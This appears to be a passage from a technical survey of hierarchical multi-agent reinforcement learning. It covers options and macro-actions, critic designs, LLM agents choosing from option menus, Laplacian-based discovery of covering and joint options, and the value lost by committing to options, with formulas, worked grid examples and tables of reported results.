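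A single agent can average over such differences because the probabilities behind them stay fixed. In a team, B is learning too, so the corner it prefers may change during training and make A's earlier experience misleading. Long options make learning harder still, because while A follows one option for 15 steps, B may finish three and choose again each time. A's single update then mixes the results of its own choice with those of B's three choices, which A may not have seen.

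### Sharing only the subtasks

In *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Makar, Mahadevan and Ghavamzadeh, 2001), agents can tell each other which high-level subtasks they are carrying out, but not which primitive actions they are taking. Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan's trash-collecting robots learn this way. If a robot knows which trash can its partner is heading for, it can learn that the other one is the better choice.

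The method builds on MAXQ, which splits the value of a subtask into the reward earned during it and the reward earned afterwards. Writing $o_i$ for agent $i$'s subtask and $o_{-i}$ for its teammates' subtasks,

$$Q_i(s,o_i,o_{-i}) = V_i(s,o_i) + C_i(s,o_i,o_{-i}).$$

Only the second term depends on the teammates, so a robot can learn to drive to a can without considering its partner. It needs to consider its partner only when choosing a can.

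On the meeting grid, an agent that knows its own cell and its partner's chosen corner needs 100 × 4 × 4 = 1,600 values to choose among four corners. Learning the walk to each corner takes another 500 values, so the four walks bring the total to 3,600. A learner that tracks both agents' cells and primitive actions needs 10,000 × 25 = 250,000 values. The smaller tables leave out how far the partner has got toward its corner.

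Chakravorty and colleagues object that a person has to design the hierarchy of subtasks, but some later methods still require this. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning for Facilitating Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hand-built tree of team sub-goals, such as "one agent holds the lever while the other stands in the passage". A planner proposes an order for the sub-goals, and the agents learn the movements that lead from one to the next.

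### Learning from common information

Distributed Option-Critic, a method from Chakravorty and colleagues, learns the options themselves as well as how to choose among them. It assumes that agents can broadcast their observations, either at every step or only sometimes. The agents' *common information* consists of everything they have broadcast and the options they have followed.

The agents can use this information to compute a *common belief*, a probability for each joint state. Suppose A broadcasts its cell and then takes two steps toward a corner without broadcasting, and each move succeeds with probability 0.8. If its silence reveals nothing, the common belief is that A has advanced two cells with probability 0.64, one cell with probability 0.32 and none with probability 0.04. A knows exactly where it is, but the common belief leaves out that knowledge so that every agent computes the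 same probabilities.

The team's problem now becomes one for an imaginary coordinator that sees only the common information and chooses joint options. This is a POMDP with a single decision-maker, and its optimal value satisfies

$$V^*(b) = \max_{\mu}\sum_{\omega}\mu(\omega \mid b)\left[r^{\omega}(b) + \gamma\sum_{\tilde o}P(\tilde o \mid b,\omega)\,V^*(b')\right],$$

where $b$ is the common belief, $\mu$ gives the probability of choosing each joint option $\omega$, $\tilde o$ is what the agents broadcast, and $b'$ is the belief afterwards. Each agent still uses its private observations to carry out its own option.

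For four agents on the 10 by 10 grid, the belief covers 100 million joint states. Chakravorty and colleagues reduce it to a separate belief about each agent, which takes only 400 probabilities but leaves out any correlation between the agents' positions.

During learning, a central *critic*, which estimates values, samples a joint state from the common belief and updates its estimates using the shared reward minus a penalty for broadcasting. Each agent then replaces its own part of the sampled state with its true state and uses the result to adjust how it acts within an option, when it ends the option and when it broadcasts.

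Chakravorty and colleagues argue that the critic's estimates converge to the optimal values if the agents try every action in every state infinitely often. They claim only that the agents' policies reach a local optimum, where small adjustments to the policies can't improve them. They also assume that the reward is a sum of individual rewards, each depending only on one agent's state and action. The meeting problem violates this assumption because its reward depends on whether the two agents are in the same cell.

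The values the critic learns also don't match the coordinator's equation. Suppose B is equally likely to be in either of two corners, and going to the right one is worth −5 while going to the wrong one is worth −20. A coordinator that doesn't know where B is can expect only −12.5. But the critic's formula takes the best option for each possible joint state and then averages, which gives −5. The critic's estimates can therefore be too high unless every agent broadcasts at every step.

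In the experiments, agents explored small grids over 40,000 episodes, with three to five repetitions. Distributed Option-Critic beat the other learners at finding goals in four rooms. It also did well when one agent had to switch on a light so that the other could find a goal. A version without a central critic made no progress on that task. But when each of two agents had to press a switch to reveal the other's goal, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that learns primitive actions, did better, though less steadily. Chakravorty and colleagues suspect that options helped little there because the agents acted simultaneously. Intermittent broadcasting lowered rewards considerably, even though agents still broadcast 61% of the time at the higher of two penalties.

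### Cutting experience where each agent's option ends

Learning is simpler if someone supplies the macro-actions and the agents learn only which to choose. *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Hoffman and Amato, 2020) uses neural networks to estimate $Q$ from an agent's history of macro-actions and macro-observations. The agents store their experience at every step, but each trains only on the records from steps when its own macro-action ended.

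Suppose A's macro-actions end after steps 2 and 6, and B's after steps 3 and 6. With a reward of −1 per step and no discounting, the same six steps give different experience to different learners:

| Learner | Periods | Reward for each period |
|---|---|---|
| A | Steps 1–2, 3–6 | −2, −4 |
| B | Steps 1–3, 4–6 | −3, −3 |
| A central learner that controls both | Steps 1–2, 3, 4–6 | −2, −1, −3 |

A and B each apply the SMDP Q-learning update to their own periods, with histories in place of states. To limit the confusion caused by a changing partner, both train on experience from the same stretch of time. They also use a smaller learning rate when a result is worse than expected, since a teammate's experimenting may have caused it.

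The central learner starts a new period whenever any macro-action ends. After step 2, only A can choose again. If the learner picks the best next pair of macro-actions from all possible pairs, that pair may require B to switch when B can't. Xiao and colleagues therefore hold the unfinished macro-actions fixed when they compute the target. This made no difference on a 4 by 4 grid, but it helped on a 30 by 30 grid, where macro-actions rarely end together.

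Their box-pushing experiment shows how macro-actions can help. Two robots can each push a small box to a goal area for 10 points, or push a large box there together for 100. The team loses 0.1 points per step and 5 points whenever a robot hits the boundary or pushes the large box alone. Each robot sees only the cell in front of it. Its macro-actions are turning, staying, going to a small box, going to the large box, and pushing.

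Over 40 runs, robots with macro-actions learned to push the large box together and earned close to the best possible reward, even on the 30 by 30 grid. Robots with primitive actions either settled for the small boxes or, on larger grids, learned nothing useful. On a large grid, two robots choosing primitive actions must make many correct moves before they first receive the 100-point reward. With macro-actions, each needs only to go to the large box and push at the right time.

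Macro-actions had a smaller advantage in a task where two robots had to catch a moving target together. In the main comparison, robots with primitive actions approached the same reward but took longer to train, so macro-actions mainly saved training time.

### Judging a choice by its own results

*Actor-critic* methods train a policy, the actor, with the help of a critic. During training, a critic can use information from every agent, while each actor learns to choose based only on its own agent's history. The agents can therefore act without communicating after training.

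*Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Tan and Amato, 2022) shows why one shared critic doesn't suit agents whose macro-actions end at different times. In the example above, B's first macro-action ends after step 3 and loses the team 3 points. But the shared critic uses the central learner's periods, and the period that ends after step 3 contains only that step, so B would update its policy as though its choice had lost 1 point.

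Their solution gives each agent its own critic. Every critic sees the whole team's information $x$, but it adds up rewards over its own agent's macro-action. The policy of agent $i$, with parameters $\theta_i$, then changes in the direction

$$E\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\log\Psi_i(m_i \mid h_i)\left(r_i + \gamma^{\tau_i}V_i(x') - V_i(x)\right)\right].$$

Here $\Psi_i(m_i \mid h_i)$ is the probability of choosing macro-action $m_i$ after history $h_i$, $\tau_i$ is how long the macro-action lasted, and $r_i$ is the reward during it. If the result is better than the critic's estimate, the bracketed term is positive and the agent becomes more likely to make that choice again.

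Xiao and colleagues tested this in a simulated warehouse where a robot arm finds tools and two or three mobile robots take them to two, three or four people. The arm takes 6 steps to find a tool and 4 to hand it to a mobile robot. The team earns 100 points for each correct delivery, but loses 20 if the delivery is late, 10 if the arm tries to hand a tool to an absent robot, and 1 per step. The robots have to learn which tool each person will need next.

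Individual critics and a shared critic did equally well in the smallest warehouse, averaged over 20 runs. The shared critic was much less effective in larger warehouses, and in the one with four people it did worse than agents that learned without central information. A central controller learned quickly at first but stopped improving, because the number of joint choices grows with each added robot. The paper shows these results as learning curves and doesn't include a table of final rewards.

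More information didn't always help. In a cooking task where three agents could work on separate parts of a salad, agents that learned independently did well. A central learner was slower because it had to choose among up to $15^3 = 3{,}375$ joint macro-actions. Learners that used primitive actions made some progress but did poorly.

Macro-actions didn't guarantee cooperation either. In a version of box pushing that gave 300 points for the large box and 20 for each small one, independent actor-critic agents learned to push the two small boxes. The team would gain only if both agents switched to the large box together. If one switched alone, the team would lose the 20 points for its small box and might also incur a penalty of 10.

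Later work has changed the history that the critics use. When one agent finishes its macro-action before another, the joint record repeats the unfinished agent's last macro-observation. *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) describes a method by Hong and colleagues that encodes each agent's history separately to avoid these duplicates.

### Language models that choose from a menu

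A language model can also serve as the policy that chooses options. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault trained teams of models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters on three games. In Cleanup, seven agents eat apples that grow only if some agents keep a river clean. In Harvest, seven agents eat apples from patches that die if picked bare. In Overcooked, two agents make and deliver soup.

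At each decision, an agent reads a description of its surroundings and a lettered menu of options, such as "clean dirt @ (4, 5)", and replies with a letter. Ordinary path-planning code then carries out the choice. The menu leaves out options that can't work, such as putting an onion in a pot when the agent isn't holding an onion. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, drafted the options from each game's source code, and a fixed algorithm learned from random play which ones to hide.

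The training method needs no critic. The team plays the game several times, and every choice made in game $k$ receives the same credit,

$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_k$ is the team's total reward in that game, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across the games. The agents share one underlying model, but each has its own *adapter*, a small set of additional weights that training can change. The table gives average scores over 20 test games.

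| Choices available | Training | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (deliveries) | Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Primitive actions | Separate adapters | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Menu of options | None | 0 | 0.20 | 76.63 |
| Options written freely, without a menu | Separate adapters | 59.70 | 0 | 91.74 |
| Menu of options | One shared adapter | 0.10 | 2.25 | 90.44 |
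| Menu of options | Separate adapters | 93.25 | 6.80 | 95.68 |

With primitive actions, nearly every training game ended with a score of zero. When all the scores are equal, no choice receives credit and the agents learn nothing. The menu gave the agents a chance of scoring, but it wasn't enough by itself in Cleanup or Overcooked. Cleanup also needed separate adapters, because some agents had to clean while others ate, and agents with a shared adapter behaved alike.

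Each row with training comes from a single run. Mao and Perrault repeated the full method five times with this model and obtained similar averages of 92.85, 6.21 and 85.41. Three other small models also went from zero to positive scores in every game.

The comparison with primitive actions still doesn't isolate the benefit of making decisions less often, because agents with options received working navigation code while the others had to learn to navigate. In Overcooked, the models made a decision on 71% of steps, so an option lasted only about 1.4 steps on average. Freely written options scored zero there, which suggests that hiding impossible choices mattered more than the length of the options.

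High rewards also didn't mean that the agents were cooperating. With options and a shared reward, they worked together only where the task required it. In the Overcooked kitchen used for the table, where either agent could deliver soup alone, one did almost all the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. In a different kitchen, where neither agent could make soup without the other, trained agents delivered an average of 7.57 soups together and none when alone.

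### Sub-goals that the models write themselves

A menu limits agents to predefined options. Language models can instead write sub-goals in free text, but these may not have clear rules for when to start and stop. *SyncPlan* (2026) describes this problem in teams where one language model writes sequences of actions for several agents. A plan may tell an agent to wait for a teammate, but the programs that carry out the plan can't reliably check a free-text instruction. Plans also go out of date while the agents are acting, and generating a new one takes time.

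One remedy is to attach explicit conditions to each action. *Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) does this for teams of writers and programmers, with actions such as "draft section" and "unit-test". The conditions for starting and finishing an action work much like an option's initiation set and termination condition. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026), higher-level models write subtasks in ordinary language, and lower-level models translate them into formal problems for a conventional planner.

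Agents can also avoid asking for a new plan at every step. *AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) found that an agent's current plan largely predicts its next one. Its agents store common sequences of plans and reuse them while a language model checks and updates the store in the background. Across four multi-agent benchmarks and three models, this raised task success by 22% on average, cut simulation delays by 65%, and halved the amount of text processed.

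The clearest comparisons between learning with and without written sub-goals involve single agents. In *HiPER* (2026), a sub-goal such as "heat the object" serves as an option. At each turn, the agent keeps its sub-goal or writes a new one, then acts. Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, found that agents trained this way often replaced a sub-goal after one turn, which defeats its purpose. The researchers added small penalties during training for switching too early and for keeping a sub-goal too long, much as Han and colleagues penalized switching in teams.

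The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over three runs, on household tasks (ALFWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). GRPO and GiGPO are training methods that don't use sub-goals.

| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO | HiPER | HiPER with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 35.9% | 59.1% | 81.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 44.7% | 51.3% | 56.5% | 67.5% |
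| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 1.6% | 7.0% | 17.2% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15.3% |

By the end of training on ALFWorld with the Qwen model, the penalties had reduced early switches from 55% of turns to 7%. Sub-goals without the penalties still helped in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, Llama on WebShop, they made no difference, and only the agents trained to keep their sub-goals for longer made any successful purchases.

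## How can a team discover useful options and sub-goals for itself?

Penalties for switching can make an agent keep its sub-goals for longer, but they don't help it find good ones. In most of the work so far, a person designed the options. Discovering them automatically requires a measure of how good a set of options is. The recurring aims are to shorten planning, help agents find rewards they have not yet seen, and make it easy to reach the joint states that matter, such as two agents in the same cell. A set of options can serve one aim but not another. For example, options for reaching the corners of the meeting grid help a single agent explore it but don't help two agents meet in the middle.

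### Choosing the best options is itself a hard problem

Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, made the first aim precise by asking for the smallest set of options that lets value iteration converge within a given number of rounds. If any option is allowed, the answer is trivial, because the best option is the optimal policy itself. They therefore considered *point options*, each of which starts in one state and ends in one other.

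Finding the smallest set of options that lets a planner finish within a given number of rounds is NP-hard, even when every action's outcome is certain. The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks, for example, for the fewest depots whose service areas together include every town. It turns this into a planning problem with a state for each town and two states for each depot. An agent goes from a town to the first state of a depot that serves it, then to that depot's second state, and then to the goal. Values spread by one state per round, so a town's value is correct after three rounds. If the limit is two rounds, adding a point option from a depot's first state straight to the goal makes the value of every town that the depot serves correct in time. The smallest set of options therefore gives the smallest set of depots, which no known algorithm finds in polynomial time.

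Approximation helps only when outcomes are certain. In that case, Jinnai and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a set of options at most about $\log n$ times the size of the smallest possible set, where $n$ is the size of the problem. No polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. When outcomes are uncertain, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result much better than adding every candidate option. Their algorithm also takes longer than solving the original problem, so it serves as a benchmark for faster heuristics. These results are for a single agent, but the problem is at least as hard for teams in general, because a single agent is a team of one.

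### Linking the most distant states

The second aim, exploration, has led to more practical methods. An agent that has never received a reward has nothing to guide it, so *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time* (Jinnai, Park and colleagues, 2019) models its behaviour as a random walk. The *cover time* is the number of steps this walk needs to visit every state. If the cover time is short, the agent will soon find the reward, wherever it is.

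Their method works on the *state-transition graph*, which has a node for each state and an edge between two states if some action can lead from one to the other. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that lists how many neighbours each state has. The graph's *Laplacian* is $L = D - A$, and its normalised form is $\mathcal{L} = D^{-1/2} L D^{-1/2}$. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, $\lambda_2$, is the *algebraic connectivity*, which measures how tightly the graph hangs together. For a graph with $n$ states, the expected cover time satisfies

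$$E[C] \le \frac{n^2 \ln n}{\lambda_2}\,(1 + o(1)),$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that vanishes as $n$ grows.

The eigenvector for $\lambda_2$ is the *Fiedler vector*. Its entries place the states along a line so that neighbours tend to be close together. A *covering option* links the two states furthest apart on this line, which have the smallest and largest entries.

Take four states in a row, numbered 1 to 4. The normalised Laplacian is

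$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.71 & 0 & 0\\ -0.71 & 1 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & -0.5 & 1 & -0.71\\ 0 & 0 & -0.71 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2, and the Fiedler vector is proportional to (−1, −0.71, 0.71, 1). The extremes are states 1 and 4, so the method adds one option from 1 to 4 and another from 4 to 1. The new edge turns the row into a ring and raises $\lambda_2$ from 0.5 to 1, which halves the bound. The actual time to visit every state also halves. A random walk that starts in state 1 takes 9 steps on average to reach state 4, having visited every other state on the way. If it can also choose the option, the average is 4.5 steps, counting the option as three.

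To add more options, the method recomputes the Fiedler vector with the new edge included and links the next pair. This greedy procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best set, because choosing several edges to maximise connectivity is also NP-hard. It also improves a bound on the cover time rather than the cover time itself, which can occasionally rise when a graph gains an edge. The theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement from a single option if the second and third eigenvalues are equal. They are equal on an empty 10 by 10 grid, where horizontal and vertical distances count equally, so the first shortcut can't raise the connectivity until a second is added.

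On a grid of four rooms, eight covering options cut the expected cover time from 1,094.8 to 672.0. Eight *eigenoptions*, an earlier kind based on several eigenvectors of the same Laplacian, cut it to 695.9. The two methods differ mainly in procedure. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) explains that covering options come one pair at a time over several rounds, while a single round can produce many eigenoptions.

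### Covering options for a whole team

A team could apply this method to its joint states, but the calculation soon becomes impossible. Finding the eigenvectors takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states. On the 10 by 10 grid, that means about $10^{12}$ operations for two agents and about $10^{24}$ for four.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent Covering Option Discovery through Kronecker Product of Factor Graphs*, avoid this by building the joint graph out of the agents' separate graphs. In the *Kronecker product* of these graphs, two joint states are neighbours if every agent can make its own part of the move in one step. This matches the true joint graph if the agents have transition independence, and otherwise only approximates it. The product's eigenvectors come from multiplying the agents' own:

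$$v(s_1,\dots,s_n) = v_1(s_1)\,v_2(s_2)\cdots v_n(s_n), \qquad \mu \approx \Bigl[1 - \prod_{i}(1-\lambda_i)\Bigr]\prod_{i} d_i.$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue for $v_i$ in agent $i$'s normalised Laplacian, $d_i$ is a neighbour count from that agent's graph, and $\mu$ is the estimated eigenvalue for the team. The planner picks the combination with the second smallest $\mu$. With $m$ states per agent, the work falls from the order of $m^{3n}$ to $nm^3$, or from $10^{24}$ to 4 million for the four agents on the grid.

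The joint states with the largest and smallest values in the resulting vector become the team's sub-goals. The method splits each one into a local sub-goal per agent, and each agent learns to reach its own sub-goal as if it were alone. A joint option may start in any joint state that the team has already explored.

Each agent can choose such a joint option separately and carry out its own part of it, or the team can choose one joint option for everybody, which leaves far fewer combinations. With five primitive actions, 16 joint options and four agents, choosing separately gives $21^4 = 194{,}481$ combinations, and choosing together gives $5^4 + 16 = 641$.

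The example that Chen and colleagues use to motivate joint options is flawed. One agent moves between two states, the other moves along a row of four, and both must move at every step. Each step therefore changes the sum of their state numbers by an even amount, so the joint states split into two halves with no route between them. Joint options appear to connect the halves where individual options don't, but any option consists of primitive moves, so it can't connect states that primitive moves leave disconnected. If the agents are allowed to wait, the halves are already connected without options.

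The experiments are better evidence. Agents in four rooms had 200 steps to all be in a goal area at the same time, and they earned no reward until they were. The table shows the average steps per episode over 1,000 training episodes and five runs, so it reflects both how fast the agents learned and how well they performed by the end. Individual options are covering options that each agent found on its own graph.

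| Agents | How they chose | Joint options | Individual options | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Separately | 17.7 | 44.5 | 23.5 |
| 3 | Separately | 28.0 | 43.9 | 191.7 |
| 4 | Separately | 43.0 | 115.1 | 200 |
| 5 | Separately | 50.8 | 199.6 | 200 |
| 5 | Together | 32.5 | Not run | 200 |
| 8, with options for pairs | Separately | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 8, with options for pairs | Together, within each pair | 64.9 | 200 | 200 |

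With two agents, joint options saved only a few steps, and individual options did worse than having no options. The advantage of joint options grew with team size, because a random search becomes less likely to bring every agent to the goal at once. For eight agents, the researchers divided the team into random pairs and found options for each pair, which was enough as long as the partners chose together. Adding more options helped pairs that chose together but hurt agents that chose separately, because they had more combinations to sort through.

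Chen, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-agent Covering Option Discovery based on Kronecker Graphs*, replaced the matrix calculation with a neural network, which let them find options for two simulated robots with continuous positions. They also measured the error from treating the agents as independent. In a small test, one agent copied the other's direction with a set probability. The product graph identified 99.9% of the sub-goals correctly when that probability was 0.3, 96.2% when it was 0.5, and 79.4% when it was 0.9. Agents that could block one another also learned the four-room tasks well. The approximation seems good enough for finding distant joint states, at least when the interference is local.

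### Do the agents respond to one another?

A correct sub-goal may still involve little coordination. Steleac, Sridharan and Abel (2026) object in *Inter-agent Relative Representations for Multi-agent Option Discovery* that Kronecker options mainly synchronise behaviours that are otherwise independent. Each agent heads for its own destination, and its policy ignores where the others are.

The product formula explains this, because when agent A's state is fixed, the joint vector is agent B's own vector multiplied by a constant. The constant can change sign, which swaps B's two extremes, but B's possible destinations are the same wherever A is. For example, suppose both agents are on the four-state row and the team uses the product of their Fiedler vectors. The value is 1 when both are at the same end and −1 when they are at opposite ends. When both are in state 2, it is 0.5, which is less than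 the 0.71 for one agent in state 1 and the other in state 2. An option that climbs this vector can bring the agents together at an end of the row, but it can't express the goal of the meeting problem, which is to be in the same state, wherever that is.

### Describing a team by how far apart it is

Steleac and colleagues keep the Laplacian but change what it describes. They first train a neural network on 500,000 transitions from agents acting at random. The network learns a distance $d(s,x)$ that reflects how many steps an agent needs to get from state $s$ to state $x$. This distance accounts for walls and can differ by direction, as when climbing a hill takes longer than descending it.

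The next step is to find the *Fermat state*, the state with the smallest total distance from all the agents:

$$F(s_1,\dots,s_n) = \arg\min_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(s_i,x).$$

Checking every possible $x$ would take too long in a large problem, so a second network estimates the Fermat state. The researchers train it to minimise the average *squared* distance, which can give a different answer. If three agents are in cells 1, 1 and 10 of a corridor, the total distance is smallest at cell 1, but the total squared distance is smallest at cell 4. With two agents, squaring does no harm because it picks the midpoint, and every cell between the agents has the same total distance.

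The method then describes the team by its total distance to this state along each feature of an agent's state. If two agents on the meeting grid are at (2, 3) and (8, 3), the description is a horizontal spread of 6 and a vertical spread of 0. A single total would also be 6 for agents at (2, 3) and (5, 6), even though they need to close a gap in both directions. Without a constraint, the network might encode everything in one of the distances or make them all equal. A penalty during training therefore discourages each distance from carrying information about the other features beyond what its own feature reveals.

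Four agents on a 15 by 15 grid have about 2.6 billion joint states, but this description uses only two numbers. A further network uses it to estimate the Laplacian's first few eigenvectors. Each eigenvector $e$ gives two options, one that increases its value and one that decreases it. The agents learn the first option from a reward of $e(s') - e(s)$ for moving from joint state $s$ to $s'$, and the second from the same reward with the opposite sign. On an otherwise empty grid, the first eigenvector yielded one option that lined the agents up along one axis and another that lined them up along the other. The next eigenvector yielded an option that aligned them on both axes, so the team learned to meet without any reward for meeting.

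Steleac and colleagues chose eigenoptions over the one-pair-at-a-time procedure because that procedure produced options that were too alike. They then added the options to a MacDec-POMDP, modified so that agents share their observations and a joint option starts only if every agent votes for it in the same step. The option ends when all the agents choose to stop, or after 50 steps.

### Picking apples and making soup

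One test was Level-Based Foraging, in which four agents on a 15 by 15 grid looked for three or five apples. The researchers required all four to be at an apple to pick it. The other was Overcooked, in the Forced Coordination kitchen, where neither agent can make soup alone, and the Counter Circuit kitchen, where the agents must move around a central counter. All agents learned by independent Q-learning, with 20 joint options for foraging and 40 for cooking. The paper plots the scores from ten runs per method but doesn't tabulate them, so only the rankings are clear.

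Agents with the new options did better than the same learners without options in all four scenarios. They also beat the other standard learners, except in Forced Coordination, where a method that sums a separate value for each agent did better. The agents with options learned more slowly at first, which the researchers attribute to options that could start anywhere.

Kronecker options did worse than the new ones. In foraging, both Kronecker options and options from the raw joint states could leave agents worse off than having no options. Steleac and colleagues suggest that both kinds send agents to the edges of the grid, where there is nothing to gain. Describing the team by one total distance worked as well as using separate distances in foraging but not in Overcooked, where an agent's state also includes its orientation and what it is holding.

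A few options were enough to improve performance. The largest gain in foraging came with the first two, and the first ten brought a notable gain in Overcooked. Six options in foraging and twenty in Overcooked sometimes did better still, but larger sets could make training unstable. Training the options took a million steps, compared with 20 million for the main foraging run and 10 million for Overcooked. The paper doesn't specify whether the million steps were for all the options together or for each one. If they were for each, training the 20 foraging options took as many steps as the main foraging run, and training the 40 Overcooked options took four times as many as the main Overcooked run.

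These tasks suit the method because an option for gathering is most of the solution when every apple needs the whole team. The description leaves out where the team is, so two agents together in the north-east corner look the same as two agents together in the south-west. It also leaves out which agent is where, and anything the agents share, such as the position of an apple. An option's training reward does not favour gathering at the apple over gathering somewhere else. Such options might help two of Amato and colleagues' warehouse robots reach the same box, but they would not indicate which depot to search first.

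The approach also assumes that the agents could in principle be in the same state. In Forced Coordination, a wall separates the agents, so the learned distances were unreliable and the researchers had to remove one coordinate by hand. For agents of different kinds, they propose comparing only the features the agents share, which worked in two small grid examples.

### Learning skills from recordings

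Both methods start from agents that know nothing about the task. Options can also come from recordings of a team that already plays well. In *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery*, Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2025) use such recordings to find skills for subgroups, since a skill for the entire team is often too rigid and a skill for one agent can't capture cooperation.

They cut the recordings into short segments, five steps long in their main tests. An encoder turns each agent's segment into a list of numbers $z_i$, and a *grouping function* assigns the agents to groups based on the full state of the game. For a group of $m$ agents, the method looks up the closest entry in a *codebook*, a fixed list of skills for groups of that size:

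$$e^* = \arg\min_{e \in E_m} \lVert (z_1,\dots,z_m) - e \rVert^2.$$

A decoder then reconstructs what the agents did from this entry alone. Training adjusts the codebook, encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, and the grouping function learns by reinforcement which groupings make this error smallest. Because the number of entries is limited, the codebook has to hold patterns that occur often. A second, hierarchical version has one codebook for individual behaviour and another for the group's joint behaviour.

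In a new task the skills stay fixed, and the agents learn only which ones to choose. Every skill lasts equally long, so all the agents choose at the same time, but an agent can't stop a skill early when something changes.

The researchers tested this on battles in the video game StarCraft. They took skills from battles with three and five marines and used them in battles with seven and ten, and did the same with mixed units. In the hardest battles, the hierarchical version did better than individual skills and ODIS, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of several tasks. They then made the reward sparse, giving agents 20 points for eliminating every enemy and nothing otherwise. Agents with skills learned from recordings still won many of their battles, while two standard learners without skills and a method that discovers skills during play never won.

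That comparison favours the recordings, because they came from well-trained agents in similar battles, and the learners that failed had no such examples. Another result raises doubts about the joint skills themselves. When the researchers split the first version's joint skills into individual pieces and let each agent choose its own, the agents consistently did better than with whole skills. Whole skills did better only in the hierarchical version, and only in the hardest battles.

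A codebook is also limited to the skills that appear in the recordings. If no three agents in the data ever cooperate, the method can't find a skill for three. In a version of StarCraft with random teams and starting positions, the recorded agents won only about 55% of their battles, but skills learned from those recordings still outperformed the earlier methods. The data therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but someone must first train a team that can play.

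### What each method needs to know about the joint state

| Method | To discover options | To use them as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Individual covering options | Each agent's own transitions | Each agent's own state |
| Kronecker-product options | Each agent's own transitions | The joint state, to determine when an option may start and when it ends |
| Fermat-state options | Joint states from random play | Shared observations and a unanimous vote |
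| Subgroup skills | Recordings of skilled play, with the full state | The full state, to form groups |

When the options are used as designed, only the individual ones suit a team that can't communicate, and those are the ones that failed with five agents in four rooms.

Some of the joint methods still work when agents choose separately. In the four-room tests, agents that did this saw only their own states, and each stopped when it reached its own part of the sub-goal. Five of them needed 50.8 steps on average, compared with 32.5 for agents that chose together. In StarCraft, agents that pick their own pieces of a group skill don't need the grouping function to match them with partners. Fermat-state options are harder to adapt, because an agent can't line up with teammates whose positions it doesn't know.

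## What is lost by restricting agents to options and committing to them?

Even a team that always knows the joint state can lose value by using options. The options may not include the behaviour the team needs, and an agent that must finish each option may keep going after a better choice appears. To separate these losses from the effects of missing information, we first assume that one planner sees every agent's position and chooses for all of them.

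### Behaviour that no pair of options can produce

Two robots start at opposite ends of a row of five cells. One must hand a package to the other in the middle cell. The handover takes one step, and both robots must stay in the cell during it. Moves never fail, the team loses one point per step until the handover is complete, and $\gamma = 0.95$. With primitive actions, the robots need two steps to reach the middle and one for the handover, so $V^* = -1 - 0.95 - 0.95^2 \approx -2.85$.

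Now suppose each robot has only two options, "go to the left end" and "go to the right end". If the robots walk toward each other, both are in the middle cell after two steps, but both leave it on the third. No sequence of these options keeps them there together. The team loses a point at every step, so $V^*_O = -1/(1-0.95) = -20$.

The robots need both the ability to change options in mid-walk and the added action "stay". Changing options alone doesn't help, because both of the original options move a robot out of the middle cell. If the robots have "stay" but must finish every walk, they never get to choose it while they are in the middle.

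Restricting agents to options does not lower the best value they can achieve if the option set includes every primitive action, because any policy over primitive actions is then also a policy over options.

A planner that compares complete plans saves no computation if agents keep their primitive actions alongside the options. It must consider every plan it would have considered without options, as well as the plans that use longer options. On the meeting grid, an agent with five primitive actions and four corner options has nine choices, so a pair of agents has 81 joint choices, compared with 25 using only primitive actions and 16 using only corner options.

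Value iteration may still be faster with the combined set of options and primitive actions. In Sutton and colleagues' test with the goal in the middle of a room, the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth round. With primitive actions alone, only cells within three steps of the goal would have had nonzero values by then. But Sutton and colleagues also cite a result by Hauskrecht and colleagues that extra options can slow value iteration if its initial values are too optimistic.

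### How good must a smaller set be?

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups states into abstract states, such as the rooms of a building, and gives each group its own options. It shows that the loss can be at most $\eta$ only if every group has at least one option whose value is within $\eta$ of the best possible. The row of five cells fails this requirement for small $\eta$, because every option makes the robots leave the middle cell when they should stay. The thesis also bounds the loss for several classes of options, and finds that building options with a stronger guarantee requires more knowledge of the problem.

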